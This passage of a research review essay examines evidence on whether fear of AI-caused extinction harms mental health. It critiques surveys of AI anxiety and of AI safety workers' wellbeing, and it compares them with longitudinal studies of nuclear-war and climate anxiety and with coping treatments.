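| Anxiety symptoms | 0.34 | 12% |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.32 | 10% |
| Sense of purpose | −0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | −0.16 | 3% |

The first two correlations are moderate. Someone whose AI anxiety is one standard deviation above average would be expected to have anxiety symptoms about a third of a standard deviation above average. Part of each correlation may come from the format of the questionnaires. On every item of the AI scale, a higher number means more anxiety, so people who tend to choose high numbers will score high on both questionnaires.

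The scale also has very little to do with extinction. Eight statements are about learning to use AI or keeping up with it, six are mostly about dependence on AI and lost jobs, and three are about humanlike robots. Only two mention AI getting out of control or robots becoming independent. Someone who gave the highest answer to those two and the lowest to all the others would score 33, less than half the average. The correlations therefore can't show whether fear of extinction goes with poor mental health.

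For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 and found that answers about AI revolting against people formed a separate group from answers about losing jobs. General unease about AI was most closely associated with fear of surveillance and misuse, and with a sense that society overlooks AI's risks. People who used AI were slightly more anxious on three of the nine measures, by 0.17 to 0.29 standard deviations. The largest of these differences puts the average user at about the 61st percentile of non-users. Age made no significant difference. Uğur and Dursun didn't measure clinical symptoms, so their survey can't show whether people who fear a revolt are unwell.

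### Guilt, emptiness and death in Saudi Arabia

*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, *Frontiers in Psychiatry*, 2024) reports a much more alarming result: of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, 96% feared death, 87.7% felt guilt over possible AI catastrophes and 93% feared condemnation because of ethical dilemmas in AI. The paper warns of "a potential psychological pandemic".

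Alkhalifah and colleagues asked 13 yes-or-no questions, which they made by putting the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before statements from a general questionnaire about existential anxiety, such as "I often feel anxious because of feelings of guilt". None of the questions mentions a catastrophe or an ethical dilemma; the researchers introduced those when they interpreted the answers.

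The prefix also makes some answers hard to interpret. Seven of the statements are reversed, so "no" counts as anxious. One of them is "I know life has meaning", to which 82% answered no. Some of those people may have despaired, but others may have meant that AI has nothing to do with whether life has meaning. The questionnaire was in English, which may have added to the confusion.

The scoring makes anxiety look more common. Five of the six concerns have two statements each, one of them reversed, and the published totals fit a rule that counted someone as anxious about a concern if they gave at least one anxious answer. Under that rule, anyone who answered yes to everything or no to everything would count as anxious about all six concerns. Random yes-or-no answers would produce rates of 75% for guilt and 87.5% for fate, which has three statements. The reported rates were 87.7% for guilt and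 86.3% for fate. Requiring two anxious answers would have lowered guilt to about 60% and emptiness from 79% to about 30%. These figures are uncertain because the published answers imply an average score of 9.6 out of 13, while the averages for different groups imply 8.8.

The best evidence against the conclusion comes from the survey's own data. Nearly half the participants said they were unaware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT, and their average score was 8.62, compared with 8.65 for people who had tried ChatGPT. If recent AI had caused the anxiety, people who hadn't heard of it should have been less anxious. Alkhalifah and colleagues could have tested this properly by giving a random half of the participants the same questionnaire without the prefix.

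The sample doesn't support a claim about the public either. The researchers recruited people through social media, half of them aged 20 to 30, and ended the survey for anyone who reported a history of mental illness, so it can't measure how common clinical distress is. They also suggest that regular use of AI may reduce anxiety, but only two participants used it daily. The survey did find that people who strongly rejected the idea that AI might take their job scored 5.85, compared with 9.35 for those who strongly agreed. This result is about job fears and may only mean that anxious people also worry about their jobs.

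### Neuroticism, loneliness and fear of a takeover

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked more directly about catastrophe in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. They recruited 402 US residents online in June 2023 and randomly assigned half of them to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Most participants disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world".

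People who were lonelier or higher in neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxiety, guilt and low mood more readily than most people) tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favourably. Those who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology tended to view it more favourably. Large-scale impact covers more than catastrophe, so the result doesn't quite show that neurotic people fear an AI takeover. Opinions may also have changed since June 2023.

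Other personality findings are less consistent. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that women who saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity tended to be less extraverted, whereas earlier research suggested that introverts viewed AI more favorably.

A link between loneliness and dark views of AI could arise in several ways. Someone who talks constantly about the end of the world may lose friends. A person who is already lonely may find the whole future threatening, including AI. Losing a job could make somebody both lonely and hostile to AI. A survey that asks everyone once would show the same correlation in all three cases, although worry about AI does harm only in the first.

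An underlying trait could also produce a correlation as large as the 0.34 that Hajek and colleagues found in Germany. If neuroticism correlated at 0.6 with both AI anxiety and anxiety symptoms, it would produce a correlation of 0.36 between the two, even if neither affected the other.

Neuroticism more plausibly causes the fear than results from it, because adults' personalities change slowly and seven months of news about ChatGPT probably didn't make many Americans neurotic. This argument doesn't work for loneliness, which can change within weeks. Asking the same people about AI and their symptoms every few months could show which rises first. An experiment would be better still, but when Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read headlines about extinction, they measured opinions and not distress.

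### People who think about the risk for a living

The public spends little time thinking about extinction, so any harm from doing so should be easier to find among people who work on the subject. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) gave personality tests to about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the widest margin on neuroticism.

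The general-population scores came from an earlier paper, and nobody matched the two groups by age or sex. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and the great majority were men. Almost all had answered a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. If the difference is real, it probably reflects who enters the field more than how the work affects them. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to bad outcomes may help draw people to AI safety. The heads of alignment organisations, however, were very optimistic by temperament.

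The most detailed figures on wellbeing come from a survey of 80 people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org, whose team ran the survey, discussed it with Rodriguez (2026) on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The forum post *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* reports that the median person had six problems. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by burnout (59%), guilt (56%), anxiety or worry (54%), and hopelessness or depression (29%). Only 22% reported fear of death. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and most of those with problems were still functioning but under chronic strain.

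These rates sound high, but ambitious young people in other insecure jobs also report many problems. A commenter on the post used an AI model to find figures for PhD students and other early-career academics:

| Problem | Greenberg's 80 respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 54%, anxiety or worry | 17%, clinically significant symptoms |
| Low mood | 29%, hopelessness or depression | 24%, clinically significant symptoms |
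| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42%, frequently |
| Loneliness | 32%, loneliness or isolation | 24%, severe, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45%, or of cutting back | 51%, because of work-related mental health |

The rows compare different things, so neither column is clearly worse. A person can report worry without having clinically significant symptoms, so the gap between 54% and 17% means little. With 80 respondents, most of Greenberg's figures could be off by about ten points either way by chance alone, and people with problems may have been more likely to respond.

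Another commenter objected that academics are unhappy because they have low pay and little job security, while AI safety is well funded. If AI safety workers are just as unhappy without those problems, the cause could be the subject itself. The first commenter replied that many of them do have insecure work. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. MATS, a well-known programme, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and 4% to 7% more recently. The reply weakens the case that working on extinction causes the unhappiness, but doesn't rule it out.

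The animal welfare workers in Greenberg's survey are a better comparison group than academics. They often belong to the same community as AI safety workers and face similar pressures, but they don't spend their days thinking about human extinction. However, if the 80 respondents split evenly between the two subjects, the rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points for the survey to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The post assumes that AI safety workers resemble the rest. It also estimates that the field loses 6% to 7% of its output to mental health problems, but that figure is an AI model's guess.

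*Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most respondents to a larger survey of the effective altruism movement, done in 2022, thought that taking part had been neutral or good for their mental health. People focused on the long-term future, who often work on extinction, didn't differ significantly from those focused on present problems such as poverty. This counts against the idea that extinction is an especially harmful subject. But respondents were judging for themselves what had affected their health, people who had left because they felt worse were less likely to answer, and the survey came before public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023. The post's writers also knew of no study comparing effective altruists with similar people outside the movement.

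In the *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, depression and anxiety were the most common problems among 352 responses. But the organisers wanted to learn about members of the effective altruism community who were struggling, and didn't design the survey to measure how common such problems were among all members.

None of these surveys reports results for forecasters, so they can't show whether estimating the probability of extinction affects people differently from working to prevent it.

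In a personal account, Bary, an effective altruist, partly attributed two years of depression and anxiety to joining the movement, but also thanked people in it for helping with the recovery. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes "a fair amount of burnout" seen during a summer at an office shared by several AI safety organisations. A commenter on the post about Greenberg's survey had also cared about animal welfare and poverty, and found AI safety more upsetting than either. The commenter thought the subject was hardest on those who live far from other people working on it, because few people around them understand.

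Clinicians describe a similar isolation. Ramaiz (2026), in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, writes that researchers often spend their first few sessions explaining their work to a therapist who knows little about AI. Ramaiz is organising free training for therapists and so has a reason to stress the need for it. Therapists can describe the problems in detail but can't tell how common they are, because they meet only people who seek help.

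### Whether fear makes people give up

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that most people who hear that AI will kill everyone come to feel that nothing can be done. The Decoder quotes him as writing that "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". He accepted that fear can focus energy on solutions, and he didn't treat fear of a risk as evidence that it was unreal.

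LeCun was responding to messages from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. One member reported "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. These first-hand reports describe more serious distress than a poll on attitudes can detect. But somebody selected them to make a point, and they are weak evidence that fear makes people give up, because their writers had joined a campaign. LeCun also complained that a small number of pessimists had too much influence over governments, so he evidently didn't think they had all given up.

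François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, described a different kind of harm. He sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement, some because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years and others because they expected it to make everyone rich. People in either group could end up poor without feeling distressed, so a survey of anxiety or depression would miss this harm. Chollet's account is not enough to estimate how many such people there are.

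Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’* reports a related complaint from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who coined the term for AI companies' habit of describing the harm their models will do while acting as if they couldn't prevent it. If LeCun is right about helplessness, such warnings could be especially discouraging, since they come from the people with the most control over the danger.

The main reply to LeCun is that fear can also lead people to act. *American apocalypse the end feels personal and imminent* (LatestLY) reports that research led by the psychologist Matthew Billet found that about a third of Americans feel the end of the world is personal and imminent. People who expected it within their lifetime saw AI, pandemics and climate change as more severe risks, feared them more, and were more willing to support costly action against them, although people who support action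 may not take it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) adds that other features of people's beliefs about the end help predict whether they want to prevent a crisis or ignore it.

Warnings of extinction may not move people who don't already expect it, even if those who do are willing to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children had the most. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. The result supports part of LeCun's case, since talk of extinction does seem a poor way to recruit the public. But a message can fail because people feel helpless, don't believe it or find it boring, and only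 helplessness is the harm he described.

People who already work on the risk are often pessimistic but keep working. The alignment researchers in the 2024 survey were still working on the problem, though they generally didn't think their field was on track to solve it. They also overestimated how pessimistic their colleagues were about progress. MATS reports that about 80% of its former fellows remain in AI safety. In Greenberg's survey, 29% reported hopelessness or depression while still in their jobs, though 52% of all respondents said psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. The two surveys would miss people who had given up entirely.

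One commenter on Greenberg's results suggested that distress and effort might rise together because both can come from believing the stakes are enormous. Someone who becomes convinced of this may change careers, work very hard and lose sleep. In that case, hopeless people could look highly engaged in a survey even if hopelessness itself makes them less engaged. To separate the effect of hopelessness from the effect of believing the stakes are enormous, researchers would have to compare people who think the risk is equally large but differ in how much they believe they can do about it, and follow them long enough to see who stops working on it.

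## What research on nuclear and climate fear adds, and what helps

Fear of a catastrophe could wear people down over years, but in most of the surveys of AI anxiety, researchers questioned people only once. Researchers have studied fear of nuclear war and climate change for longer, and some followed up with the same people later.

### Teenagers who feared nuclear war

Surveys of teenagers during the Cold War found that fear of war was common, more so among girls than boys. Several studies found more psychological distress among the most fearful, but one author argued that worry about nuclear war went with good mental health. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) review this work in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* and note that none of it had followed people over time. They add that the fear seems to fade in adulthood.

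Their own study began in the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991. They asked pupils at ten Finnish high schools how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks, with answers from "not at all" to "daily". Just under half the pupils agreed to take part in a follow-up, and 92% of those replied in 1995. The researchers excluded anyone who had used mental health services by 1991, which left 626 people. Among them, 27.5% of the young women and 13.7% of the young men had feared nuclear war at least once a week.

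In 1995 the participants filled in a questionnaire that screens for common problems such as anxiety and depression.

| Fear of nuclear war before the Gulf War | People | Probable disorder in 1995 | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 |

The last column adjusts for general anxiousness and for how maturely people dealt with stress. Chance could explain the figure for the middle group, but is unlikely to explain the one for the most fearful. Poikolainen and colleagues call this a twofold risk, which overstates it, because doubling the odds of a common problem less than doubles the risk. If the risk starts at 24%, doubling the odds raises it to about 39%.

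Fear of nuclear war came before the disorder, so it may have helped cause it. But general anxiousness was a much stronger predictor, with odds about four and a half times as high in the most anxious group as in the least anxious. Adjusting for anxiousness and how people dealt with stress lowered the odds ratio for nuclear fear from 2.27 to 2.01, and a more thorough measure of anxiousness might have lowered it further. The analysis also didn't compare nuclear war with other fears, so teenagers who worried every week about illness or exams might have been just as likely to develop the disorder. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that the fear may only have been a sign of an existing vulnerability.

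A more recent result suggests that the scale of the catastrophe may matter less than one would expect. Hajek, Kretzler and König (*Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Fear of nuclear war was associated with higher odds of probable depression (odds ratio 1.22), but so was fear of conventional war (1.25). If the thought of losing civilisation were especially harmful, the odds ratio for nuclear war should have been clearly higher.

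### How common climate anxiety is

In a survey of people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 75% said the future frightened them and 45% said worry about the climate harmed their daily lives, according to *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*. McLean (2024), in *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?*, instead gave 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which asks whether thoughts of climate change cause nightmares, crying, poor concentration or trouble at work. Scores were very low, and McLean concluded that clinically significant climate anxiety is fairly rare. The participants weren't all young, which may explain part of the difference. It is also much easier to agree that worry affects your life than to report nightmares about climate change.

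*A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont) combined 25 studies that used this scale, with 15,944 participants in 20 countries. People with higher climate anxiety tended to have lower wellbeing. The correlation was −0.30, so the two measures share about 9% of their variation. The German survey of AI anxiety found a similar correlation. Individual correlations in the meta-analysis ranged from −0.66 to slightly above zero, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

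Part of the correlation may come from overlap between the questionnaires, because the climate scale and many measures of anxiety and depression all ask about sleep and concentration. As one would expect from this, the correlation was stronger for symptoms than for positive measures such as life satisfaction.

Gago and colleagues also tested whether environmental identity, or attachment to nature, changes the correlation. They report in the abstract that the correlation was stronger in samples with a strong environmental identity, but in the results section that it was stronger in samples with a weak one. The published coefficient fits the results section. If that section is right, being devoted to a cause doesn't make anxiety about it more harmful and may make it less harmful.

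Dunne (2025), in *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*, describes a larger analysis of 94 studies and about 170,000 people. It also found lower wellbeing among people with climate anxiety, along with more climate action. The links with age, sex and action held after the researchers allowed for general anxiety, so climate anxiety seems to be more than just general anxiety. Both analyses combine correlations, so neither can show whether climate anxiety makes people unwell.

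### Whether worry comes before distress

The best evidence on whether climate concern worsens mental health comes from *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025). The researchers asked people born around Bristol in the early 1990s how concerned they were about climate change when they were about 30, then measured their wellbeing about a year later and their depression and anxiety after that. Reviewers approved the plan before the researchers saw the mental health results, so the researchers couldn't pick the analysis with the most striking result.

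| Concern at about 30 | Later depression (0–30) | Later anxiety (0–21) | Later wellbeing (14–70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 8.3 | 5.8 | 45.9 |
| Some | 8.0 | 5.4 | 47.0 |
| Very concerned | 8.6 | 6.0 | 47.1 |

The differences were small even before adjustment, and they almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for earlier mental health, personality, income and other background factors.

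The main analysis covered 5,146 people, but only about 420 of them had answered every question it used. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, and the smaller group with complete data gave similar but much less precise results. They estimated that they could reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, which is 1.5 points on the depression scale. There could still be a smaller average effect, or a larger effect on a vulnerable few that an average would hide. The study also measured concern, which is milder than fear, so it doesn't contradict the Finnish result about weekly fear.

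Other studies that followed people over time found small or mixed effects. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* reports that concern about climate change predicted a rise in distress over a year in a New Zealand panel. However, PsyPost's *Longitudinal study finds no association between climate concern and life satisfaction* describes a study of 14,049 members of a New Zealand panel that found no link between concern and life satisfaction. Major-Smith and colleagues cite a study of 11 European countries in which people worried about the climate were somewhat more likely to have anxiety later, but showed little difference in depression or sleep. That study didn't adjust for earlier mental health, so some of them may have been anxious before they worried about the climate.

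*Disentangling climate worry and psychological distress* (2026) found that among 34,318 people in Britain, beliefs about the climate predicted later distress, and distress predicted later beliefs. A sample that large can detect effects too small to matter to anyone's health, so this doesn't conflict much with the Bristol result.

Together, the studies suggest that ordinary concern about a global danger does little lasting harm to the average person. Frequent fear is a better warning sign of later illness, whether it causes the illness or is only more common in people who were already at risk.

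### Whether acting relieves worry

People who worry about the climate generally do more about it than others. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found this in Britain for both private choices and activism. Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues surveyed 12,246 people for *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*. *Eco-anxiety’s dual role in adherence to the Mediterranean and DASH diets* reports that anxious people in that survey had lower wellbeing in 31 of 32 countries but did more for the environment in only 24.

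McLean surveyed the same 700 adults once a month for five months to test whether anxiety drives people to act and whether acting then calms them. People who were more anxious than their own usual level one month did not take more action than usual the next, and people who took more action than usual were no calmer the next month. Anxiety was so low in this sample that action had little to relieve, so the result may not apply to people in serious distress.

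McLean's finding fits the suggestion that distress and effort rise together in AI safety workers because both come from believing the stakes are enormous, even if neither affects the other.

Fear can also accompany withdrawal. Gago and colleagues describe research on "eco-paralysis", in which people feel too overwhelmed to do anything useful. They add that personal efforts can make anxiety worse by reminding people that no individual can solve the problem. In the Bristol study, taking more personal action didn't protect concerned people. Among the very concerned, the predicted depression score was 7.5 for people who had taken no action and 9.7 for those who had taken 15 different actions, though Major-Smith and colleagues consider the evidence for this pattern weak at best.

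Studies of collective action, such as protests and campaigns, have found mixed results. *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge* describes a Canadian survey in which people who took individual action were less distressed and those who took collective action were more distressed. An earlier survey after severe bushfires had found the same. But Major-Smith and colleagues cite research in which collective action weakened the link between climate anxiety and poor mental health. These findings could both be true if activists are more distressed than other people on average but cope better with their anxiety than they would alone.

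Feeling able to make a difference doesn't clearly protect people either. In *Disentangling climate worry and psychological distress*, people who thought individuals could influence political decisions seemed the most vulnerable. Someone who feels able to change an outcome may blame themselves for it as well as feel sad about it.

### Fear that need not be an illness

In *Existential anxiety, psychological flexibility, and deep resilience to climate crises*, Weems, Poleacovsch and colleagues (2025) treat worry about a catastrophe as part of a much older existential anxiety. They draw on the theologian Paul Tillich, who described three kinds of existential anxiety: about fate and death, about emptiness and meaninglessness, and about guilt and condemnation. On this view, such anxiety is part of being human, and some of it is neither good nor bad in itself. The important factor is psychological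 flexibility, which is the ability to notice a fear, adjust to the situation and still act on one's values.

Their paper is an argument and doesn't test whether flexibility helps, but it cites some relevant data. In one survey of 771 people, concern about climate change was more strongly linked to distress among the less flexible. In another survey, of 325 New Orleans teenagers who had lived through hurricanes, 79% reported anxiety about guilt and 80% about emptiness. The Saudi survey that warned of a "psychological pandemic" over AI found similar rates, 88% and 79%, using what appears to be the same questionnaire. Such answers seem to be common among people with different worries, so they can't by themselves show that anyone is ill.

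Weems and colleagues also point out that resigning oneself to a danger can be good for a person but bad for society. Resigned people may worry less and feel better, but a society of them won't do much about the danger. Too much fear can be as bad as too little. Someone who feels no anxiety as a hurricane approaches may stay at home, and someone who panics may make a poor decision about where to go.

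Clara Kühner, who led the analysis of 94 studies, told Dunne that climate anxiety is "a normal healthy reaction to an actual threat". She recommends professional help when the anxiety disturbs sleep or daily life. *Scoping review*, which covers climate worry in children and young adults, explains why a healthy reaction is hard to tell from a disorder. People with depression or an anxiety disorder typically expect a future that is unrealistically bad. When the threat is real, a gloomy forecast alone isn't a symptom, but someone whose forecast is correct can still need help sleeping.

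### What might help

Psychologists recommend several ways of coping with fear of a global danger, most of them on the strength of surveys and theory.

**Doing something about the problem** is what psychologists call problem-focused coping. Hedrih (2023), in *Heightened climate change concerns in adolescents linked to lower life satisfaction*, describes a survey in which this coping partly explained the link between worry and greener behaviour. The worried adolescents still had lower wellbeing. Together with McLean's result, this suggests that people should choose actions for their effect on the danger, without expecting those actions to calm them down.

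**Finding meaning.** Meaning-focused coping is looking for purpose or grounds for hope in a situation that one can't quickly change. One example from Weems and colleagues is a family that finds purpose in working for a shared future. They argue for this kind of coping from theory and didn't compare people who tried it with people who didn't.

**Acceptance-based therapy.** Acceptance and commitment therapy tries to reduce how much a fear controls what patients do, without arguing them out of it. This suits fears of dangers that may be real, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials with cancer patients, whose fears are often well founded. *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* combines these trials. Compared with usual care, the therapy reduced anxiety by 0.58 standard deviations, which would leave the average patient less anxious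 than about 72% of those who didn't get it. It was not clearly better than a waiting list or another form of support, so the benefit may come partly from a therapist's regular attention.

A danger to everyone also differs from a personal illness, and therapists have less direct evidence on how to treat fear of it. *Climate anxiety among nursing students* notes that nobody had published a test of acceptance-based therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness for climate anxiety in that group.

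**Cognitive behavioural therapy** helps people to examine distressing thoughts and change what they do in response. Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024) say in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* that an online version had already shown promise. They interviewed nine people who had completed an eight-week course. Interviews like these can improve a treatment, but they can't show that it works, because some people would have felt better after eight weeks anyway. Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues (2025) have published a plan, *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People*, for a randomised feasibility trial of digital training for young people distressed about the climate. The trial is mainly meant to establish whether a larger one would be practical.

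**Joining others.** Transcend's *Making a Difference Makes You Happy* describes studies in which political activism was associated with pleasant emotions, greater life satisfaction and a stronger sense of connection. The studies covered activism in general, and people frightened of a catastrophe may react differently, as the Canadian results suggest. People can also spread alarm to one another. In *The bidirectional relationship between interpersonal climate change discussion and climate change anxiety*, people who talked more about climate change later became more anxious, and anxious people later talked about it more.

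**Limiting the news.** Ogunbode and colleagues found more climate anxiety among people who came across more information about the effects of climate change. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found that fear of nuclear war was only slightly higher among Czech students who followed news of the war more often. Both results are correlations, and frightened people may look for more news. To find out whether a break from the news helps, researchers would have to ask a random half of a worried group to take one. A break takes little effort and is easy to end, so a person who sleeps badly after reading about extinction at night loses little by trying one.

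### How much of this applies to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that ordinary concern does little harm to the average person. Much like the Bristol participants, most people who tell a pollster that AI worries them have an opinion about a distant problem and spend little time on it. The results are less informative about people who think about extinction every day, and several features of AI make the comparison even harder.

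Fear of AI differs from nuclear and climate fear partly in its short timeline. Climate change unfolds over decades, and people can fear nuclear war for a lifetime without expecting it in any particular year. Someone who takes Christiano's warning seriously may expect a takeover before the end of 2029. That could make the fear more intense and, as Chollet reported, lead some people to stop saving for retirement. None of the climate studies measured this kind of harm.

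The Finnish study gives some reason to doubt that fear of an AI catastrophe would end once the predicted date passed. By 1995 the Gulf War and the Cold War were over, yet the teenagers who had feared nuclear war every week were still more likely to have problems. The fear may have done harm that outlasted the crisis, or the teenagers may simply have been prone to anxiety, in which case they had probably found other things to fear. People who expect AI to kill them by 2030 may also replace that date with a later one.

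Experts disagree far more about AI than about whether the climate is warming. According to a press release carried by idw, climate anxiety is closely linked to a belief that scientists agree on the causes and dangers of climate change. Open disagreement about AI may therefore spare much of the public some anxiety. It may do less for people in AI safety organisations, where most colleagues share the worry and the experts they meet seem to agree.

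Kühner can call climate anxiety healthy because the threat is well established, but people disagree about the threat from AI, so there is no agreed standard for how much fear of it is reasonable. A therapist can still treat insomnia without deciding which forecast is right, which is a good reason to prefer methods that don't depend on persuading patients that they are wrong.

Another difference is that almost anyone can act on climate change by flying less or eating less meat, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI. Studies of individual climate action are therefore of little use in deciding what a worried member of the public should do about AI. Studies of campaigning are more relevant, but their results are the most mixed.

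The comparison is weakest for people who build the technology they fear. Most climate research surveys the public, although *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* studied Chilean scholars who work on the subject. Their climate anxiety correlated with general anxiety at 0.47, a stronger correlation than in most samples of the public. But these scholars study the danger without producing it, so a closer comparison for AI developers who expect a catastrophe would be oil engineers who expect one.

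Such a person may have real influence over the outcome, which could make them feel less helpless but also guilty. In the British study of 34,318 people, a belief in responsibility was the belief most clearly linked to greater distress, and an AI developer has far more to feel responsible for than someone who drives to work. Guilt can be useful if it leads a developer to insist on better safeguards, refuse a project or speak publicly. It can also lead them to resign, which may bring relief but leaves the work to colleagues who worry less.

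For developers, feeling better isn't always a good sign. A treatment has worked if it helps an anxious student stop dwelling on extinction. But if it helped an engineer stop thinking about a flaw they could fix, it would put other people in more danger, even though the engineer felt better.
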